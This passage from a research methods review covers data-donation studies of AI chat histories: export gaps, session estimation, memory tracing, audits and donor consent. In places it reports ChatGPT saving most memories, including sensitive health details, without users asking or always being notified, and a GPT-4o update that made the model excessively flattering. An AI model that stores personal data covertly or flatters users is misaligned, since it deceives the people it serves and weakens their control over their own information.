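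Sorting all the messages by time and ignoring branches would instead place the harsh letter just before the edited request, as if the assistant had taken it into account when writing the friendlier one. It would also count each version of an edited prompt separately. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026), a study of health information in ChatGPT histories, sorted each conversation's messages by time and counted 1,086,489 user prompts, a total that may include several versions of the same question. This matters little for the share of conversations that mention health, one of the study's main results, but it would distort a measure of how often people ask questions.

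A file can also contain replies that the user never saw. Google's *Export Gemini data*, which describes a tool for administrators of workplace accounts, explains that Gemini drafts three replies to each prompt and shows the user one by default. The export includes all three, so counting every reply as exposure could triple the estimate of how much text the user saw.

### How long is a conversation?

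Timestamps can be just as misleading. A conversation with messages at 09:00 and 09:04 one day and at 09:02 the next spans just over 24 hours, but the user may have spent only a few minutes on it.

Published averages have this problem too. In the 300 histories that Karnam and colleagues collected, the average conversation lasted 16.6 hours and had about six turns, which take far less than 16 hours of active use. The standard deviation was 198.7 hours, more than eight days, so a minority of threads that people reopened weeks later probably accounts for much of the average. Karnam and colleagues compared their donors with 300 heavy users of WildChat, a collection of chats from a free chatbot service whose users knew their conversations would be shared. The WildChat conversations averaged 0.4 hours and 2.6 turns. Karnam and colleagues concluded that their dataset captures longer and more continuous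 conversations. The number of turns supports this, but the hours depend more on how often people return to old threads.

Researchers can estimate time spent by dividing the messages into sessions. They choose an idle threshold, such as 30 minutes, and start a new session whenever the gap between consecutive messages is longer than that. If the messages have times t₁, …, tₙ in order, and the threshold is τ, the estimated time of use is the sum of all the gaps tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ no longer than τ.

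With a threshold of 30 minutes, the example contains one session of four minutes and another with a single message and no measurable length. With a threshold of three minutes, it contains three sessions, none with a measurable length. With a threshold of 24 hours, it contains one session of 24 hours and two minutes. The 30-minute threshold is clearly the most sensible here, but no threshold is correct for everyone, because a person may spend 40 minutes reading a long reply or leave for lunch after ten minutes. A finding about time spent should therefore hold under several thresholds. It is still an estimate, since the log does not show how long the user kept reading after the last message.

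Sessions are best calculated from all of a user's conversations together. If someone switches between two threads for an hour, separate calculations could count that hour twice. Messages on abandoned branches also belong in the calculation, because the user spent time on them. ChatGPT's timestamps count seconds in universal time, so a study of late-night use also needs the donor's time zone.

Sessions don't reliably separate topics, because a user can move from a tax question to a recipe in the same thread within a minute. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), which analysed more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 American users of ChatGPT and Gemini, therefore split threads of more than ten prompts by their wording. Consecutive prompts stayed together if they shared an uncommon word, and a longer prompt with no such overlap started a new piece. The method takes little computation,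 but it will split a topic when the user switches to different words for it, and the shorter threads it leaves whole can still mix several topics.

*When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* calls the resulting pieces "conversations", while *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* uses the word for a whole stored thread. Readers must convert one unit into the other before comparing the number of conversations per user in the two studies.

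### Tracing ChatGPT's memories

Some of the most revealing messages in a ChatGPT package are not part of what the user and the assistant write to each other. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, used these messages to find out how ChatGPT's memories are created. They studied 80 of the donors whose histories Karnam and colleagues had collected, most of them in Europe or the United States.

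ChatGPT saves a memory by calling a tool named "bio", which then adds the confirmation "model set context updated" to the conversation. The team searched for this confirmation and followed its parent field to the assistant message that called the tool and contains the text of the memory. They then went back to the user message just before it. In one case, a user had asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana." The visible text of the chat alone would not have been enough to link the note to the request.

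The team found 2,050 memories in 1,058 conversations from 65 of the 80 donors. To see who had initiated them, the researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory". Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request, and ChatGPT saved the other 96% without one. OpenAI's rules allow the assistant to save useful details without being asked, but this may surprise users who think they control its memory.

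The 96% could be too high, because the search phrases that the paper lists are all in English and 30 of the 65 donors mostly wrote in other languages. Zaman and Hoque largely avoided this problem in their study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan by searching in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu and allowing for spelling mistakes. They still found no explicit request behind 95.36% of 7,051 memories from 766 users. Both studies may miss indirect requests, such as telling the assistant to keep its answers short from now on, but these would have to be very common to change the overall result. Zaman and Hoque also found, when they tried ChatGPT themselves, that its "memory updated" notice did not appear every time, so some users may never have known that a memory existed.

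Dash and colleagues then had GPT-4o label the contents. It labeled 28% of the memories as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it. That seems low, since even the note about Nirvana would count. The model may have counted mainly details such as names and occupations. It labeled 7% of the memories as containing especially sensitive data, most often about health, and 54% of the donors had at least one such memory. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asks for it. These percentages are rough, because the model agreed with the human annotators only 74% of the time on a sample of 100 memories.

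About half of the memories (52%) described something psychological, and the model's judgments on this matched people's 93% of the time. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded a desire, such as wanting to make big changes in one's life, while only 14% included an emotion. ChatGPT seems to favor saving lasting goals over passing moods, as OpenAI says it should.

The study also reports that 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users said. It measures grounding as the fraction of a memory's words that also appear in the donor's current conversation or in memories from earlier ones. This can inflate the figure, because a long history will contain many of the same words by chance, and an earlier memory can make a later one look well supported. When the researchers compared each memory with only the message that triggered it, the figure fell to 47%.

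In a second, more informative test, GPT-4o rated how well each memory followed from the conversation. It judged 77% to be direct statements or fair summaries of what the user had said, 14% to be reasonable inferences, 5% to have weak support and 4% to have none. In a check of 50 memories, people agreed with these ratings about 94% of the time. Some of the unsupported memories may still be accurate, because they came from uploaded files that GPT-4o could not see. ChatGPT's notes about its users thus appear mostly faithful, with a tendency to turn a passing request into a fact about the person.

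The team also trained smaller open models to predict what ChatGPT would remember and to rephrase questions so that they reveal less about the user. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. In a test with 36 questions, GPT-4o rated at least 94% of the new versions as more private, and human raters found 87% to 91% of them still as useful. This is a promising way to protect users, but the test was very small.

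For research on access packages, the tracing method is the more important contribution. It uncovered behaviour that few users would have noticed, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent records of saved memories. But the method counts updates as they happened, so it does not show which memories an account still held on the day of the export. It may also stop working, because OpenAI has since introduced "dreaming", which builds memories in the background from many conversations at once. Neither study covers this system. A memory that draws on dozens of conversations has no single message behind it, so there may be no parent field to follow.

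## What is missing from the package, and how can a researcher tell?

Information can be missing from an access package for four reasons: the user deleted it or never saved it, it is in another account or service, the provider holds it but leaves it out, or nobody recorded it. The reason determines who could supply the missing information. A donor can tell researchers about a chat they deleted, but only the provider can supply a safety score it keeps on its own servers.

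### Chats the user deleted or never saved

A deleted ChatGPT conversation disappears from the user's account immediately and will not be in later exports. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, the company then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already separated the chat from the account or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. OpenAI's support staff cannot restore a deleted chat.

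Temporary chats don't appear in the history, but users can now save one as an ordinary chat, according to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. A package may therefore include the few temporary chats that the donor wanted to keep, which are probably not typical of the rest.

The table compares three assistants' rules for personal accounts. Its sources are OpenAI's pages, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, Google's help page *Gemini* (2025), and time limits that Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues (2026) collected in *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems*.

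| Type of chat | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted by the user | Leaves the history at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Leaves the history at once and Anthropic's systems within 30 days, with exceptions | Leaves the history, but Google keeps copies seen by human reviewers for up to three years, unconnected to the account |
| Temporary or "incognito" | OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days | Anthropic keeps it for 30 days | Google keeps it for 72 hours |
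| Ordinary | Stays until the user deletes it | No automatic deletion mentioned | Google deletes it after 18 months by default |

Gemini users can change the 18-month automatic deletion period to 3 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off, according to the website Terms.Law. They can also stop Google from saving their activity. New chats then stay with the account for up to 72 hours but never appear in the activity record from which users export their history.

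The assistants also differ in how much a user has to delete at once. Gemini users can delete a single prompt, while ChatGPT users have to delete the whole conversation (Ohrimenko, 2026, *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*). A ChatGPT user who regrets one sentence about their health may therefore delete an hour of unrelated chat along with it.

Deleted information can leave traces. In one of Ohrimenko's examples, a Gemini user removed the messages that mentioned Paris, but later replies in the same chat still revealed where the user lived. In another, a Copilot user deleted a saved memory, but the fact remained in the chat history. Researchers can use such traces to spot gaps. However, donors may also hand over information they believe they have deleted, so researchers should warn them before they upload anything.

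### Chats in other accounts and services

A package covers one account with one provider. If someone moves from ChatGPT to Claude, their ChatGPT package will show declining use, even if they use AI more than before. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have no account from which to export those chats.

Work accounts are a particular problem. Most company workspaces have no export button, and OpenAI warns that people who merge a personal workspace into a managed one may lose the ability to export their earlier chats. A donor whose employer adopts ChatGPT could lose years of history this way. Anthropic lets members of Team and Enterprise plans export their own chats only if an owner of the organisation has turned this on. OpenAI also lets owners of Enterprise workspaces limit how long chats are kept, to as little as 90 days.

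Some assistants pass data to other companies. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure for a specific purpose, can send information to an outside service to carry out an action. That service has its own privacy policy and may keep the data longer than OpenAI would, so the donor would have to send it a separate request.

Researchers cannot find any of these chats by examining the package. They have to ask donors which assistants they use, at home and at work, and when they started and stopped using each one.

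### Data that the provider holds but may not export

Anthropic's automated safety systems flag some Claude chats as violating its usage policy. The company keeps the text of a flagged chat for up to two years and the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years. In describing the export, Anthropic mentions neither the scores nor flagged chats that the user has since deleted. A donor would probably need to make a formal access request to see them.

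OpenAI may use limited information from earlier conversations to make ChatGPT respond more safely in rare, high-risk situations, even when the user has turned memory off. A reply to someone in distress could therefore depend on a conversation from weeks before, with nothing in the current chat to show it. The published lists of files in a ChatGPT package include no file for this safety context, for traits that OpenAI has inferred about the user, or for experiments in which a provider gives some users a different version of the product to compare the results. The lists do not prove that OpenAI stores all of this data or that it withholds any of it.

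Two other omissions make it harder to explain why an assistant replied as it did. The first is the system prompt, the instructions that the provider places before the conversation, which can change the tone of every reply. OpenAI does not promise on its export page to include it. The second is the exact model version. ChatGPT's file often gives a model name, but providers can change a model without renaming it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, then withdrew it within days, and the model's name stayed the same throughout.

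Courts can also make a provider keep chats that its users have deleted. In 2025, The New York Times and other publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement obtained an order requiring it to preserve ChatGPT conversations. VentureBeat's *Sam Altman calls for AI privilege as OpenAI clarifies court order* reports that OpenAI kept deleted and temporary chats as a result. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers, and OpenAI's obligations under it ended on 26 September 2025. In an update that October, OpenAI said it would keep a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025, which only a small legal and security team could access. It no longer had to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

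OpenAI may therefore still have a copy of a chat that an American deleted in June 2025, even if the chat is missing from that person's access package. Europeans have a stronger right to request such a copy, but there is less reason to think OpenAI has one. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that the publishers have since accused OpenAI of deleting ChatGPT logs and asked the court to sanction it. Access packages could not settle that dispute, because they contain only what the provider returned.

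### Events that nobody recorded

A chat history usually doesn't show whether the user read a reply to the end, pasted it into an email or followed its advice. Much of this happens outside the assistant, and no access request can recover it.

When an event is missing from a package, outsiders often cannot tell whether the provider never recorded it or recorded it and left it out. Kochar and colleagues note that AI agents can observe how long people spend on a task and which text they delete before sending a prompt, so either explanation is possible when a package contains no abandoned drafts. Social media packages have had the same ambiguity. Hase and colleagues report that older Facebook and Twitter packages did not list the posts a user had seen, but newer ones do. The platforms evidently collect this data now, but its inclusion does not show when they started.

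### Which gaps create false trends?

A gap distorts a trend when the share of missing data changes over time. If a donor always deletes a third of their chats about money, the package will contain too few of those chats, but a rise or fall over the year will still be visible.

Older chats, however, have had more time to disappear. Suppose someone has 20 chats a month about their relationship, all year long. In December they delete half of the chats from January to September because they find them embarrassing, but keep all the later ones. Their package then shows 10 chats a month through September and 20 a month afterwards. A researcher might conclude that the user's reliance on the assistant had doubled, when it had not changed. If someone starts using temporary chats for embarrassing questions, the researcher might make the opposite error, because the topic seems to fade from the user's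 life.

Retention limits can do the same to a whole sample. Imagine 100 Gemini users who each send 30 prompts a month and never change their habits. Of these, 20 have set automatic deletion to 3 months, 60 have kept the default of 18 months, and 20 have chosen 36 months. If a researcher adds up all the prompts in their packages by month, the total looks like this:

| Month | Donors whose chats survive | Prompts in the packages |
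|---|---|---|
| 24 months ago | 20 | 600 |
| 12 months ago | 80 | 2,400 |
| Last month | 100 | 3,000 |

Use seems to have grown fivefold in two years. To avoid this error, researchers should ask donors for their deletion setting and treat any month before the cut-off as missing, not as a month without activity. For each month, they can then calculate prompts per donor using only donors whose records reach back that far, which in this example gives the correct 30 every month.

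Because system prompts and safety scores are missing, a researcher may attribute a change in the assistant's behaviour to the user when the provider had altered the assistant's instructions. Their absence doesn't affect chat counts.

### An audit of TikTok, Instagram and YouTube

The most thorough published test of access packages, *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2025), compared social media packages from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube with independent logs of what had happened on the accounts. Some of the same researchers collected 300 ChatGPT histories for *Bowling with ChatGPT*.

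To show why an audit was necessary, Karnam and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of researchers who had used access packages had concerns about the packages' reliability. The figure comes from *It is time to ensure research access to platform data*, a 2024 article by Valkenburg and colleagues in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The 86% is the share of researchers who were worried, not the share of packages that had faults.

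The team set up audit accounts and wrote software that moved the mouse, watched short videos and liked some of them at random. In each session, the software watched 20 to 25 videos for 15 to 60 seconds each. The browser saved all its traffic with the platform's servers, and the team used this log as the record of what had really happened. They ran nearly thirty sessions per platform between October and December 2024 and requested the accounts' packages repeatedly, about once a week for Instagram and TikTok and about once a month for YouTube.

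They also paid 80 people to donate packages, ten each from Germany, France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom, Brazil, the United States and India. The Indian donors gave only Instagram and YouTube data because India has banned TikTok.

The audit tested completeness by comparing the number of logged activities with the number in the package. It tested correctness by checking whether dates and videos matched, using the Jaccard similarity (the number of entries in both records divided by the number in at least one). It tested consistency by checking whether entries in an earlier package were still in a later one, and whether different donors received histories of similar length.

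| Test | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of watched videos | All from the home feed, none from the Reels feed | 100% | 99.5% |
| Correctness of watched videos (date and content together) | 91% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Largest difference in timestamps | About 1 minute | About 5 seconds | About 5 seconds |
| Earlier entries missing from a later package | 6% of likes | None found | 12% of watched videos |
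| Length of donors' viewing history | Mostly about 6 or 13 days | Often about 180 or 455 days | No visible cut-off |

The most serious fault is that Instagram's package recorded the likes the audit account had given to Reels but not the Reels it had watched. A researcher who relied on the package would have missed every Reel the user watched without liking it. Instagram's lower score for correctness is less worrying, since some of the video creators had changed their usernames or deleted their accounts.

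The YouTube result shows that a later package can omit entries that an earlier one included. About 62% of the entries that vanished between two packages were advertisements, and the rest were videos that no longer existed on the platform. A package requested in March could therefore lack December entries that would have appeared in one requested in January.

Karnam and colleagues rate TikTok's packages as the most reliable, which is true of recent activity. But among the 49 donors who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, some received about six months of viewing history and others about fifteen months. The length of the history varied among donors within Germany and within France, while donors in the United States and Brazil mostly got about 180 days. Ten donors per country are too few to say much about regional differences, but these results show that an audit lasting a few weeks can give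 a perfect score to a provider that discards everything older than six months.

The tests of completeness and correctness also used only one audit account per platform, on a desktop computer. Packages from phone users might have other faults.

### How to audit an AI assistant

In October 2026, Kochar and colleagues read the privacy documentation of 30 AI products from 18 companies and listed the controls that users have over their data. They did not test whether the controls work, and they left data export out of their classification. Only 40% of the settings they found had a documented default, which shows how little a researcher can learn from documentation alone.

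To test an assistant's package, researchers could adapt the method of Karnam and colleagues. Suppose they operate one ChatGPT account for a month and send it 200 scripted prompts, each with a unique code word so they can find it later. They record the screen and log the time, chat mode and reply for each prompt. They send 30 of the prompts in temporary chats, and before requesting the package they delete the chats that contain another 20. The package should contain the remaining 150 prompts, but it contains 148.

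The package contains 148 of the 150 prompts that should remain, and this 98.7% measures how well OpenAI's export works. However, the account's full activity was 200 prompts, so a researcher would see 74% of it.

The 74% does not apply to ordinary donors, because the researchers chose how many prompts to hide. To estimate completeness for real users, they would need to know how often people delete chats or use temporary ones. If donors sent 5% of their prompts in temporary chats and later deleted another 5%, and the export lost the same share of the rest as in the audit, their packages would hold about 0.90 × 98.7%, or 89%, of their prompts.

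The researchers should also match prompts one by one, not just count them. A package with 148 prompts might contain 145 of the expected ones plus three from a chat the researchers had deleted, and the total would hide both errors.

Even if the package had returned all 150 prompts, a loss rate as high as 2% would still be reasonably compatible with that result. If the export loses each prompt with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no losses among n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the loss rate at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, that limit is roughly 3/n (the rule of three), which gives 2% for 150 prompts. With two losses, as in the example, the same reasoning allows a loss rate of about 4%.

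The missing Reels show why the assumption of independence matters. Exports may lose whole conversations or everything from one feature. If the 150 prompts belong to only 15 conversations and the export loses conversations as a whole, the researchers have only 15 observations, and the loss rate could be as high as 18% even if every prompt appears in the export. If only five of the prompts used voice mode, the loss rate for voice could be as high as 45% even if all five appear. An audit should therefore spread its prompts over many conversations and include enough prompts for each feature that donors use, such as voice, images, edited prompts and custom GPTs, on both phones and computers.

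Researchers should also test more than one account. If a fault affects 5% of accounts, they need to test 59 to have a 95% chance of encountering it. They should request the packages again after six months and after a year, because a retention limit only becomes visible once the account is older than the limit.

OpenAI may still have copies of temporary and deleted chats for up to 30 days. A formal access request made within that time would show whether the company returns them, which the export button cannot test. Given the case law on abusive requests, a volunteer with an established account would be better placed to make this request than researchers with a new one.

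Researchers can't use an audit account to tell whether a provider has left out its own inferences. They can compare the package with what they typed and what they saw on the screen, but they have no record of the safety classifier's scores or which experiment the account was in.

### Checks on donated files

In most studies, researchers will not have an audit account that matches each donor, but they can look for signs of missing data in the files.

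The simplest check is for gaps in the dates. If someone chats nearly every day and then not at all for three weeks, the researcher can ask whether they were on holiday, switched to another assistant or deleted something. The researcher can also compare donors. If many histories go back the same number of days, as the TikTok ones did at about 180 and 455 days, the provider has probably imposed a limit. If they begin on the same calendar date, the more likely cause is a change in the product or the export.

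In ChatGPT packages, researchers can check whether every message's parent ID exists in the file. A broken link suggests a fault in the export or in the researchers' own processing. A deleted message is an unlikely cause, because ChatGPT users can only delete whole conversations, which leaves no broken links. The lists of ratings and shared conversations are more useful for finding deletions. If a donor rated or shared a conversation that does not appear in the package, it has probably gone missing, but this check cannot find missing conversations that the donor never rated or shared.

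Impossible values are another warning sign. One project that Hase and colleagues reviewed found a Google package that recorded the user walking 200 kilometres in 30 minutes. In a chat history, the equivalent would be a reply timestamped before its prompt, or a model name that appears before the model's release.

If donors request their packages repeatedly, researchers can calculate what share of the entries in an earlier package reappear in a later one. Missing entries suggest deletion by the user, automatic deletion or an unstable export, and the donor can often say which. Monthly packages also preserve chats that the donor later deletes. This makes the data more complete, but the donor may have deleted a chat so that nobody would read it. The consent form should explain what happens to such chats.

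Donors can also help by comparing the package with what they see in the app. OpenAI recommends that users who think their export is incomplete check that it came from the right account and workspace, then report whether the missing chat still appears in ChatGPT. A chat that appears in the app but not in the package is strong evidence of a faulty export. Karnam and colleagues found such a gap on all three platforms, where the apps showed users how much time they had spent on them but the packages omitted this information.

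All these checks depend on finding some inconsistency. If a provider always leaves out the same type of data and every reference to it, the files will look complete.

### What researchers ask of platforms

Hase and colleagues make four recommendations, which they wrote for social media platforms but which apply just as well to AI assistants.

They want a permanent link through which users can request their data from an app or a browser, filter it, and receive it in a machine-readable format by default. The files should remain available for at least 30 days. ChatGPT and Claude currently give users 24 hours to download an export requested from the settings.

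They also ask for public documentation, including a complete and legally binding list of the data that a platform collects about its users. The documentation should explain how the platform measures each variable and which ones an algorithm has inferred. The platform should also announce changes at least 30 days in advance. In one of the projects they reviewed, Google changed its file formats in the middle of data collection and did not respond when the researchers asked for help. OpenAI's new export viewer explains the files in the package, but not what the company has left out. A binding list would probably do more to make packages complete than any of the other proposals, because researchers could compare each package with what the provider had committed to.

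Hase and colleagues say that the packages should be complete and include the context of what users saw, such as whether the platform had recommended a video. For an AI assistant, the equivalent would be the system prompt, the stored memories and the exact model version behind each reply.

Finally, they recommend letting users authorise researchers to obtain data directly from the platform. A donor could, for example, give a university access to six months of chats without downloading anything. The provider would still compile the data, so researchers would need audits as much as before, but they could collect the same fields from every donor on the same day.

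## How are packages collected, and who ends up in the sample?

Most donation studies follow roughly the same steps as the one in Utrecht, from recruitment to payment. People drop out along the way, and those who finish can differ from those who don't.

### From the invitation to the package

Researchers often find donors through websites where people do small tasks for money. Karnam and colleagues recruited the 300 donors for their InVivoGPT dataset on Prolific, a website for research participants. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used Clickworker, which offers many kinds of online work. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead used flyers at an American university and collected ChatGPT histories from 36 undergraduates. *AI-Wrapped* (Fang, Karny and colleagues, 2026) recruited 82 participants through advertisements on social media.

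The channel strongly affects who takes part. Of the 82 people in the study by Fang and colleagues, 72% were under 35 and 67% had at least a bachelor's degree. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that few of their donors have salaried office jobs, so their data probably understate how much people use ChatGPT for work. Ammari and colleagues didn't ask students for their age, gender or subject, which protected the students' privacy but left no way to tell what kinds of students the results describe.

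Before donors request anything, they should know which files the researchers want, who will read them, how long the researchers will keep them, and whether an AI company will process them. The consent form should also mention later projects, because researchers often reuse donated histories, as in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*.

Researchers can let participants share only part of their package. Karnam and colleagues required participants to share their conversations but made the other files optional. Zhao and colleagues recommend letting people choose which services, types of data and time periods to share. In a Swiss experiment, *Trust by Context, Not by Design?* (2026), some participants could also choose what researchers might use their data for, where it would be stored and for how long. Those participants had just finished a short test of a chatbot, so they had a much clearer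 idea of what they were sharing than people who donate three years of chats.

The wait for the package is another obstacle. *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026), a study of Facebook and Instagram, found that more people dropped out when researchers asked for data covering longer periods, largely because the platforms took longer to deliver it. This is a problem for research on long-term effects, which needs long histories. According to Hase and colleagues, some platforms don't notify users when the package is ready, so researchers may have to send reminders. In the Utrecht study, a research assistant sat with the students, which de Schipper considers crucial for motivating them to finish. That is plausible, but the study had 15 students and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the assistant's presence helped.

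### Filtering on the donor's own device

Most donation software is based on the principle that researchers should extract and receive only the data they need to answer their question. Boeschoten and colleagues set out this principle in a 2022 framework, which Zhao and colleagues summarise. Port, the tool that the Utrecht team used, applies the principle.

*Privacy preserving local analysis of digital trace data* (2021) explains that the data extraction script runs in the donor's browser. The script is written in Python, which browsers can't normally run, so Port uses Pyodide, a version of Python that works there.

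Local processing only protects the data that the script leaves out. The Utrecht script extracted all the conversations, so it kept the students' profile details private but not the most sensitive part of the package. Researchers who want to know how often people use ChatGPT at night could extract only the timestamps. Similarly, Dona, a donation tool for WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram messages, passes on details such as the time and length of each message but never the text. But researchers would need the text to study whether an assistant flatters its users, and Zhao and colleagues warn that removing the content can remove what researchers want to measure.

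Ammari and colleagues filtered the data after the upload. Students sent their full exports to a secure server, where the team anonymised them before analysis. This is simpler for donors, but they have to trust the university with everything in the file, even if only briefly.

Reviewing the data is also harder for donors than consent forms tend to suggest. InVivoGPT's donors had an average of 461 conversations each. At ten seconds per conversation, reviewing them would take 77 minutes, longer than the whole session in Utrecht. A search box helps people find the chats they remember, but not the ones they have forgotten. Most donors therefore consent knowing what kind of data they are sharing, but not exactly what it contains.

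Donors who remove conversations are likely to remove the ones that embarrass them, so the remaining chats may underrepresent topics such as sex, illness or cheating. Researchers could have the software count the deleted conversations by month, so they would know where the record has gaps without learning what the donor wanted to hide.

### Upload, survey and payment

When researchers pay for uploads, some people may try to submit the same history twice or use someone else's account. Fang and colleagues compared usage statistics to look for duplicates, and they limited repeat submissions from the same internet address. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had donors confirm that the account was their own, a simple check that dishonest donors can easily pass.

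The survey is most useful before the upload, because it then also covers people who later decide not to donate. Karnam and colleagues gave theirs afterwards, so it can't show how donors differed from people who gave up.

Paid participants sometimes use ChatGPT to answer surveys, but this is probably a small problem for most surveys on Prolific. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of the studies they had taken part in. While 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study, it had contributed to only 1% of their 712,930 submissions. The share of submissions made with help from any AI could be higher, because three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services.

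Karnam and colleagues paid participants $2 for the survey, $5 for the conversations and up to $5 for the optional files. Ammari and colleagues paid up to $20. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella set a fixed amount in each country, at or above the local minimum wage for the time they expected the task to take.

Fang and colleagues offered participants a personal report, modelled on Spotify's yearly summary, that described their main topics, good and bad habits, and communication style. Participants found it accurate, and several were surprised by how much they had told the assistant. Some wanted tools to help them change their behaviour. A report like this may attract people who are already curious about their AI use. It could also distort the results of a study that collects a second package from the same people, because donors who have just learned how much they disclose may start disclosing less.

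Commercial research panels also collect exports, typically paying participants for them. Measure Protocol's *ChatGPT Data File Retro* guides panel members through the export. The company promises to encrypt the data, restrict access to authorised staff and use the data only for aggregated insights into how people use ChatGPT. The instructions don't specify how long the company keeps the chats or how it treats information about other people in them.

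### Other people and sensitive topics

A donor who has asked ChatGPT how to support a sister with depression can agree to share their own data, but they can't consent for the sister. The GDPR doesn't apply to people's purely personal activities, but it does apply to a university that collects records of them. It also gives special protection to data on health, religion, political opinions and sex life. The university therefore needs a legal basis other than the donor's consent to use the sister's data, such as the rules that allow research in the public interest under suitable safeguards.

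Asking the sister for permission would reveal to her that the donor had discussed her illness with a chatbot, and asking everyone is impractical when a history mentions hundreds of people. Most researchers instead try to remove identifying details.

Software can remove only some of the personal details in a conversation. Fang and colleagues used a program that recognises names of people, places and organisations, along with email addresses and phone numbers, but it would miss a phrase like "my sister, who runs the only bakery in the village". Roy Chowdhury and Garimella removed names and contact details on the donors' own devices, but acknowledge that no automatic method reliably removes life events, workplaces and descriptions of other people.

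They therefore withheld the conversations and released labels for each one, such as its topic and month, joined to the donor's age, gender and country. Academics can apply for access to part of the text if they agree not to identify anyone or share it. The examples in the paper are paraphrases without exact ages, place names or rare combinations of details. This seems a sensible compromise, although outsiders can't check the labels unless the team approves their application.

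### Sending donated chats to a language model

Few teams can read hundreds of thousands of conversations, so most use a language model to label them. If a company runs that model, donated chats leave the university's servers.

Karnam and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and point out that donors had already disclosed their conversations to a model from the same family. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a donor may have deleted a chat from ChatGPT after exporting it, and OpenAI would then receive it again. The team also promised not to share the data with third parties. Under the GDPR, a company that only processes data on a researcher's behalf isn't a third party, but donors could easily understand the promise differently.

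Roy Chowdhury and Garimella state more explicitly that AI companies receive the text for classification, under terms that rule out using it for training. One of these companies is Google, a competitor of OpenAI. Its model processed the first ten turns of each conversation to help group the conversations by topic, including chats that donors had previously shared only with OpenAI.

Fang and colleagues reduced the risk by having OpenAI agree not to retain the text and by keeping only the resulting analysis themselves. Without the text, nobody can correct the labels if the model made mistakes. Researchers can also run an open model on their own server, which keeps the text in the university and still lets them repeat the analysis.

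### Should researchers keep a link to the donor?

Researchers can give each donor a code and keep a separate list that matches codes to people. They need some link like this to delete the data of a donor who changes their mind, request another package a year later, or contact someone whose recent messages mention suicide. But the link could also let a hacker or a court connect years of private conversations to a named person.

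Recruitment platforms let researchers contact donors without knowing their names. Prolific, for example, knows who its members are, but researchers can work with an ID and send messages through the website. If follow-up isn't necessary, the software could instead give each donor a random code, which they could quote to withdraw without giving a name.

Deleting the list doesn't make the data anonymous. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that several years of life events can identify a person even without a name, so donors also need a date by which the researchers will delete the chats. Karnam and colleagues promise to delete them within three years of finishing their project.

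Sehgal and colleagues could compare ChatGPT histories with Prolific records only because they could contact earlier donors again. They invited 767 people who had donated ChatGPT histories for an unrelated study to share their Prolific records. The invitation didn't mention that they had been chosen because of their earlier donation. The consent form said that the researchers might use a code to connect the answers to "prior research records", but it didn't name the ChatGPT histories.

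This vagueness had a scientific advantage, because workers who knew the purpose might have refused in order to hide their AI use. An ethics board approved the study. But many participants probably didn't realise that researchers would check whether they had used ChatGPT on paid work, sometimes against the rules. A clearer form would have been fairer to them, even if it meant collecting less data.

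### How many people finish?

Sehgal and colleagues also report that 767 of the 2,884 people who agreed to take part and met the requirements (27%) donated their ChatGPT history. When the team later asked these donors for their Prolific records, 425 (55%) provided them. The second rate is higher partly because everyone asked had already completed one donation.

The 27% in Sehgal et al. is close to the rate in *Do you have two minutes to talk about your data* (Keusch et al., 2024), where roughly a quarter of the Facebook users studied donated their data. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, since Sehgal et al. counted only people who had already agreed to take part and used ChatGPT every week. Karnam et al. and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella describe their recruitment but don't say how many people they asked, so readers can't calculate a rate for either study.

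A low completion rate does not prove that a sample is biased. Sehgal and colleagues found that the 425 people who returned for the follow-up had used ChatGPT about as much as the 342 who did not, with a median of 1.18 messages a day in both groups. This suggests that dropout did not skew the follow-up toward heavier or lighter users. But everyone in the comparison had already donated once, so it does not cover the 2,117 people who never shared their ChatGPT history.

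Trust in researchers probably affects who donates. Zhao and colleagues report that people in the Facebook study who trusted researchers more were more willing to donate and more likely to succeed. They also cite a study of four social media platforms in which TikTok users were less likely to complete a donation than users of the other three. If donation rates also vary between AI assistants, a difference between ChatGPT users and Claude users might partly reflect who was willing to donate. Sample bias is still a problem in donation studies, according to *How Representative Are Data Donations?*, Bruns's (2026) notes on a conference talk by Ernesto de León.

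### Eligibility rules

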